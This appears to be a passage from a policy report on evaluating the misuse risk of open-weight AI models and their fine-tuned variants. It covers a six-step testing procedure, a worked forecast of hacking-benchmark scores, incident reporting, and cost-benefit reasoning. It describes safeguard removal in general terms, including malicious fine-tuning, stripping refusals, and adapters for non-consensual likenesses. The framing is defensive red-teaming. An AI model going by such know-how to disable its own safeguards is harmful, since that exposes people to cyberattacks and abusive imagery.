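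A newer European rule depends on purpose instead of computing, so it doesn't exempt an adapter because it took little computing to train. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly create such material if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that the ban applies to deployers who use a system for this purpose. However, the ban concerns AI systems, and neither firm discusses whether an adapter file is a system before somebody loads it into a model.

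### A procedure in six steps

Published proposals contain most of what a developer needs to assess later variants. In the table, "synthesis" marks a step or calculation that combines findings from several sources but does not appear in any of them in this form.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Test the official model at its best | Established evaluation practice |
| 2. Test public variants of the previous model | Synthesis; Casper and colleagues call for ways to test thousands of variants |
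| 3. Train specialized versions at several budgets | OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss; using several budgets is a synthesis |
| 4. Compare with available alternatives | Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk |
| 5. Add a margin for later gains | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*; the calculation is a synthesis |
| 6. Watch model hubs after release | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* |

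The developer should first write down which attackers it has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial. A developer that has done this in advance can't respond to a bad score by deciding that only weak attackers matter. It should also publish the score at which it would stop the release, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

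A developer tests the official model at its best by giving it suitable tools, good prompts and several attempts at each task, and by recording refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, the developer may later credit fine-tuning with an ability the model already had. Technical settings can also affect the results, as the misleading first test of GLM-5.3 by Japan's AI Safety Institute showed.

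The previous model's variants show what capabilities people with real motives and budgets managed to add. A random sample is a poor way to find the dangerous variants. If 3 of 3,000 variants are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of including any of them. The developer should therefore also test the most downloaded variants and any whose descriptions mention the skill being assessed. It should then retest the highest-scoring variants on new tasks, because the best of many scores is partly luck. A company releasing its first model can study the variants of a similar model from another developer.

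The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four kinds of user. Ordinary users run models without changing them. Skilled developers train adapters on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents around it, and the best-resourced actors have expertise and computing comparable to those of the model's developer. The specialized training runs could use budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million to represent the last three groups. The most expensive run gives the best estimate of the capabilities that will eventually circulate, because a professional team can publish a variant that ordinary users then download. The cheaper runs help predict how soon someone will reach those capabilities and how many people could do so privately.

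At each budget, the developer should make one change at a time, such as first removing refusals, then adding a search tool, then training on specialist data. Testing gpt-oss this way showed that the expensive biology training added little.

Some threats are cheap to test for. At Civitai's listed price of about $2 per adapter, the developer of an image model could train one adapter for each of 100 consenting volunteers for about $200 and measure how often each adapter produces a recognizable face. Casper and colleagues found no reported test of modified versions for any of the six image and video models they checked.

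Comparing a model with available alternatives is fair only if the alternatives get the same tools and training, which they did not in OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss.

A margin is necessary because the developer's own training runs will usually fall short of the best that outsiders achieve over the following years. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that present tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The shortfall on the previous model offers a way to estimate the margin:

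margin = score of the previous model's best public variant − score of the developer's own specialized version of that model

The developer can run the second test long after the previous release, but should use only data and training methods that were available when that release came out. Newer ones would make the shortfall look too small.

After release, the developer should check the hubs regularly for new variants and retest the promising ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends new tests when a developer materially changes a model's training, its tools or the way it is released. Retesting is needed because results go out of date. The finding that Japan's institute based on GLM-5.2, for example, was already out of date when it was published.

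### A worked example

Suppose a small company wants to publish the weights of a language model. The company tests its models on 400 hacking tasks and has announced that it will not release a model freely if a public variant is likely to solve more than 40% of them within 18 months. It can't afford a million-dollar training run. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Previous model | New model | Best rival open model |
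|---|---|---|---|
| Official release, with good tools and prompts | 18% | 31% | 27% |
| Specialized version, $100 budget | 19% | 33% | 28% |
| Specialized version, $10,000 budget | 23% | 37% | 31% |
| Best public variant after 18 months | 29% (measured) | 43% (forecast) | 37% (forecast) |

The official release scores 31% and the company's best specialized version scores 37%, so both are under the limit. But when the company specialized its previous model in the same way, that model scored 23%, and someone on a model hub eventually got it to 29%. Adding this 6-point margin to 37% gives a forecast of 43%, which is over the limit.

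Adding percentage points is crude, because a model that already solves 97% of the tasks cannot gain another 6 points. The company can instead compare odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The previous model's odds rose by a factor of 1.37, from 0.23/0.77 to 0.29/0.71. Multiplying the new model's odds of 0.37/0.63 by the same factor gives odds of about 0.80, or a forecast success rate of 45%. Both methods lead to the same decision here.

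The forecast is still uncertain, mainly because a single earlier model is poor evidence of how much outsiders will add to the next. If the true result follows a bell curve centered on 43% with a standard deviation of 5 points, there is a 73% chance that a variant exceeds 40%. The company could better estimate this spread by repeating the comparison for several older models, including other developers'. It also has to guard against sampling error in the test, which has a standard error of about 2.4 points at these scores.

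If outsiders improve the rival model by the same margin, its best variant will reach 37%. Releasing the new model would then raise the best score available to attackers by about 6 points, taking it past the limit, so both the fixed limit and the comparison with the rival count against an unrestricted release. If the rival's best variant were also expected to reach 43%, withholding the new model would protect few people. The company would then have to choose between keeping its promise and matching its rival's release. If many developers in the same position chose to match their rivals, they could raise the baseline together.

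A company with a forecast of 43% could still give others access to the model. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, it could offer the model through its own servers, or give the weights to vetted researchers and security teams first. Z.ai, which helped produce the framework, did the latter with GLM-5.3, and the framework presents this as an example. The partners had two weeks, which was enough time to examine the model but probably too little to fix many of the flaws it could exploit. A company with an 18-month forecast could let defenders use the specialized version for several months before publishing anything.

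Restricted access can also be compatible with an open licence. The European Commission still considers a model openly released if the provider verifies users' identities without unfairly discriminating, for instance by country. However, any verified user who has the weights can pass them on.

### What incident reports can add

Incident reports reveal harms that no benchmark measures. Nobody testing GLM-5.3's hacking skills would have predicted that people looking for uncensored models would download files containing hidden malware. A single report can also disprove a reassuring forecast, for example if police find that a novice used a small fine-tuned model to carry out an attack that its developer had judged impossible.

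The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The provider of a closed model can search its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model learns of an incident only if somebody else reports it, and the report may not name the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests watching for abuse of comparable closed models as an indirect signal. This can reveal what criminals are trying to do, but it misses those who avoid closed models because providers monitor them.

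The number of incident reports doesn't measure how risky a model is unless it is adjusted for how much the model is used. Suppose that 30 incidents involve a model with 10 million downloads and 10 involve a model with 100,000. The first has three times as many incidents, but the second has about 33 times as many per download. This comparison is still rough, because downloads are a poor measure of use.

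The other gaps concern cause. An analyst who wants to know how much harm variants of a particular model added would need to calculate

added incidents = R × v × (1 − a)

where R is the number of reported incidents of some kind, v is the share that involved a variant of the model, and a is the share of those that would have happened anyway with the official release or another tool. Suppose that there were 200 reports in a year. If v could be anywhere from 10% to 60% and a from 30% to 90%, the variants added between 2 and 84 of the reported incidents. Collecting more reports would barely narrow that range, while better information about each incident could narrow it a great deal.

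Bengio and colleagues state that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse imagery. This statement concerns v. It does not show how many of the same offenders would otherwise have used an image editor, which is a question about a.

Investigators could record some of the missing information. Police who seize a computer can note the hashes of its model files, which would identify an adapter even if the owner had renamed it. They could also record the base model, any search or hacking tools connected to it, and whether the offender had tried something else first. In a hacking case with surviving logs, an evaluator could give the official release the same task in a sealed test network. If the official release succeeds as often as the fine-tuned variant, the fine-tuning probably made little difference.

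These details would arrive too late to affect the decision about the model involved, but they would be useful for the decision about the next model because they show which skills attackers lacked and what they were willing to pay for.

### False alarms and the benefits of open adaptation

In the worked example, there is a 27% chance that no variant would have exceeded the limit, in which case the company would have restricted the model unnecessarily. How much that matters depends on what people would have done with the model.

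Open weights allow work that a closed model's provider may not permit or support. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model themselves, and some of the best variants that Kahana and colleagues found had reported scores only in Southeast Asian languages. Security teams can adapt a model to their own networks and keep using it during an attack, even if a provider suspends their account. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also lists competition among developers and a wider spread of influence over AI as benefits. These two are hard to measure, but they are much of the reason people object to leaving the most capable systems with a few companies.

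Safety research also depends on openness. The studies of refusal removal, data filtering and tamper resistance described earlier all required access to weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. They also argue that keeping some models closed could seriously hinder open science or concentrate power, while releasing others could enable acute misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that closed developers often adopt protective techniques first worked out on open models, so restricting open models could eventually make closed ones less safe.

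A simple calculation helps to relate these benefits to the forecast. Releasing the model is worthwhile on balance if the benefit exceeds the expected added harm:

B > p × m × H

Here B is the benefit lost by withholding the weights, p is the probability that a dangerous variant appears and causes harm, H is the amount of harm, and m is the share of that harm that would not have happened with other tools. If B is $50 million, H is $1 billion and m is 20%, the release is worthwhile as long as p is below 25%. If equally good alternatives reduce m to 4%, even certain harm would not justify withholding the model. If m is 20% but H is $10 billion, withholding is justified when p is above 2.5%.

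Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, but the calculation shows why people who agree about a forecast can still disagree about a release. Supporters of openness usually think B is large and m is small, and they are often right about m when a model only matches existing ones. They can also argue that m is sometimes negative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk in a way that allows for decreases, as would happen with a model that helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

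Weighing total benefits against total harms works least well when one group gets the benefits and another suffers the harm. A better image model for artists does not compensate a girl whose classmates use it to make sexual images of her. For threats like this, a fixed requirement that the model and its foreseeable variants resist such use makes more sense. The new European ban partly works this way, because it requires providers to take reasonable safety measures regardless of how useful the system is.

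A company that wrongly delays a release for six months loses six months of benefits but can still publish afterwards, whereas a company that wrongly publishes can't take the weights back. This favours caution when a forecast is close to the limit, but it doesn't justify indefinite delay, since there will always be another test to run. A company can make a delay credible by announcing beforehand how long it will last and what result would end it.

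Small developers also object that elaborate tests favour rich companies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* addresses this by recommending lighter checks for models well below the frontier. That is reasonable for hacking or biology, where a weak model adds little to what stronger ones already offer, but it would be a mistake for likenesses of real people, because a modest image model with a cheap adapter can do serious damage. Public institutes could also bear much of the cost by testing variants of popular models and publishing how much each one's capabilities differ from those of the official release. Every developer could then use those results to set a margin for later fine-tuning without repeating the work.

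### What can still be done after release

If a public variant turns out to be more dangerous than forecast, the developer can't recall the weights, but it can take down its own copies and ask hubs to remove the variant or limit downloads to verified users. If the model is too large for a home computer, as GLM-5.3 is, companies that run it on their own servers can also restrict its use. They have no such control over a small image adapter, which people can run on their own computers.

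A hub has to recognize a variant before it can remove it, and a hash identifies only exact copies. Researchers have developed methods that compare two models' weights to infer whether one descends from the other. They have also developed watermarks, which are hidden marks that developers can build into weights. According to Casper and colleagues, current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization. The methods for inferring descent don't yet handle models merged from several parents, and covering a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, so they are more useful for investigating one suspicious upload than for checking every new one.

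A developer can also publish a corrected version, but unlike an update to a closed model, it reaches only people who choose to install it. Those who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one. The new version still protects ordinary users from accidental faults, and businesses that build products on the model have good reason to switch.

The remaining measures reduce the harm a variant can do. If a developer finds that its model can exploit certain kinds of software flaw, it can warn the makers of that software and give their engineers the specialized version to search for those flaws. Companies that manufacture DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works whichever model gave the advice. Victims of fake sexual images need platforms to remove the images quickly, whether they were made with an adapter or an image editor. Such defences take time to build, so the forecast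 is useful even if the company decides to publish the model, because defenders can use it to prepare for roughly what is coming and when.

The company can then check its forecast against later results. If the best variant of the new model reaches 46% after 18 months instead of the forecast 43%, the company's own training fell short by 9 points, and the company should use a larger margin for the next release.
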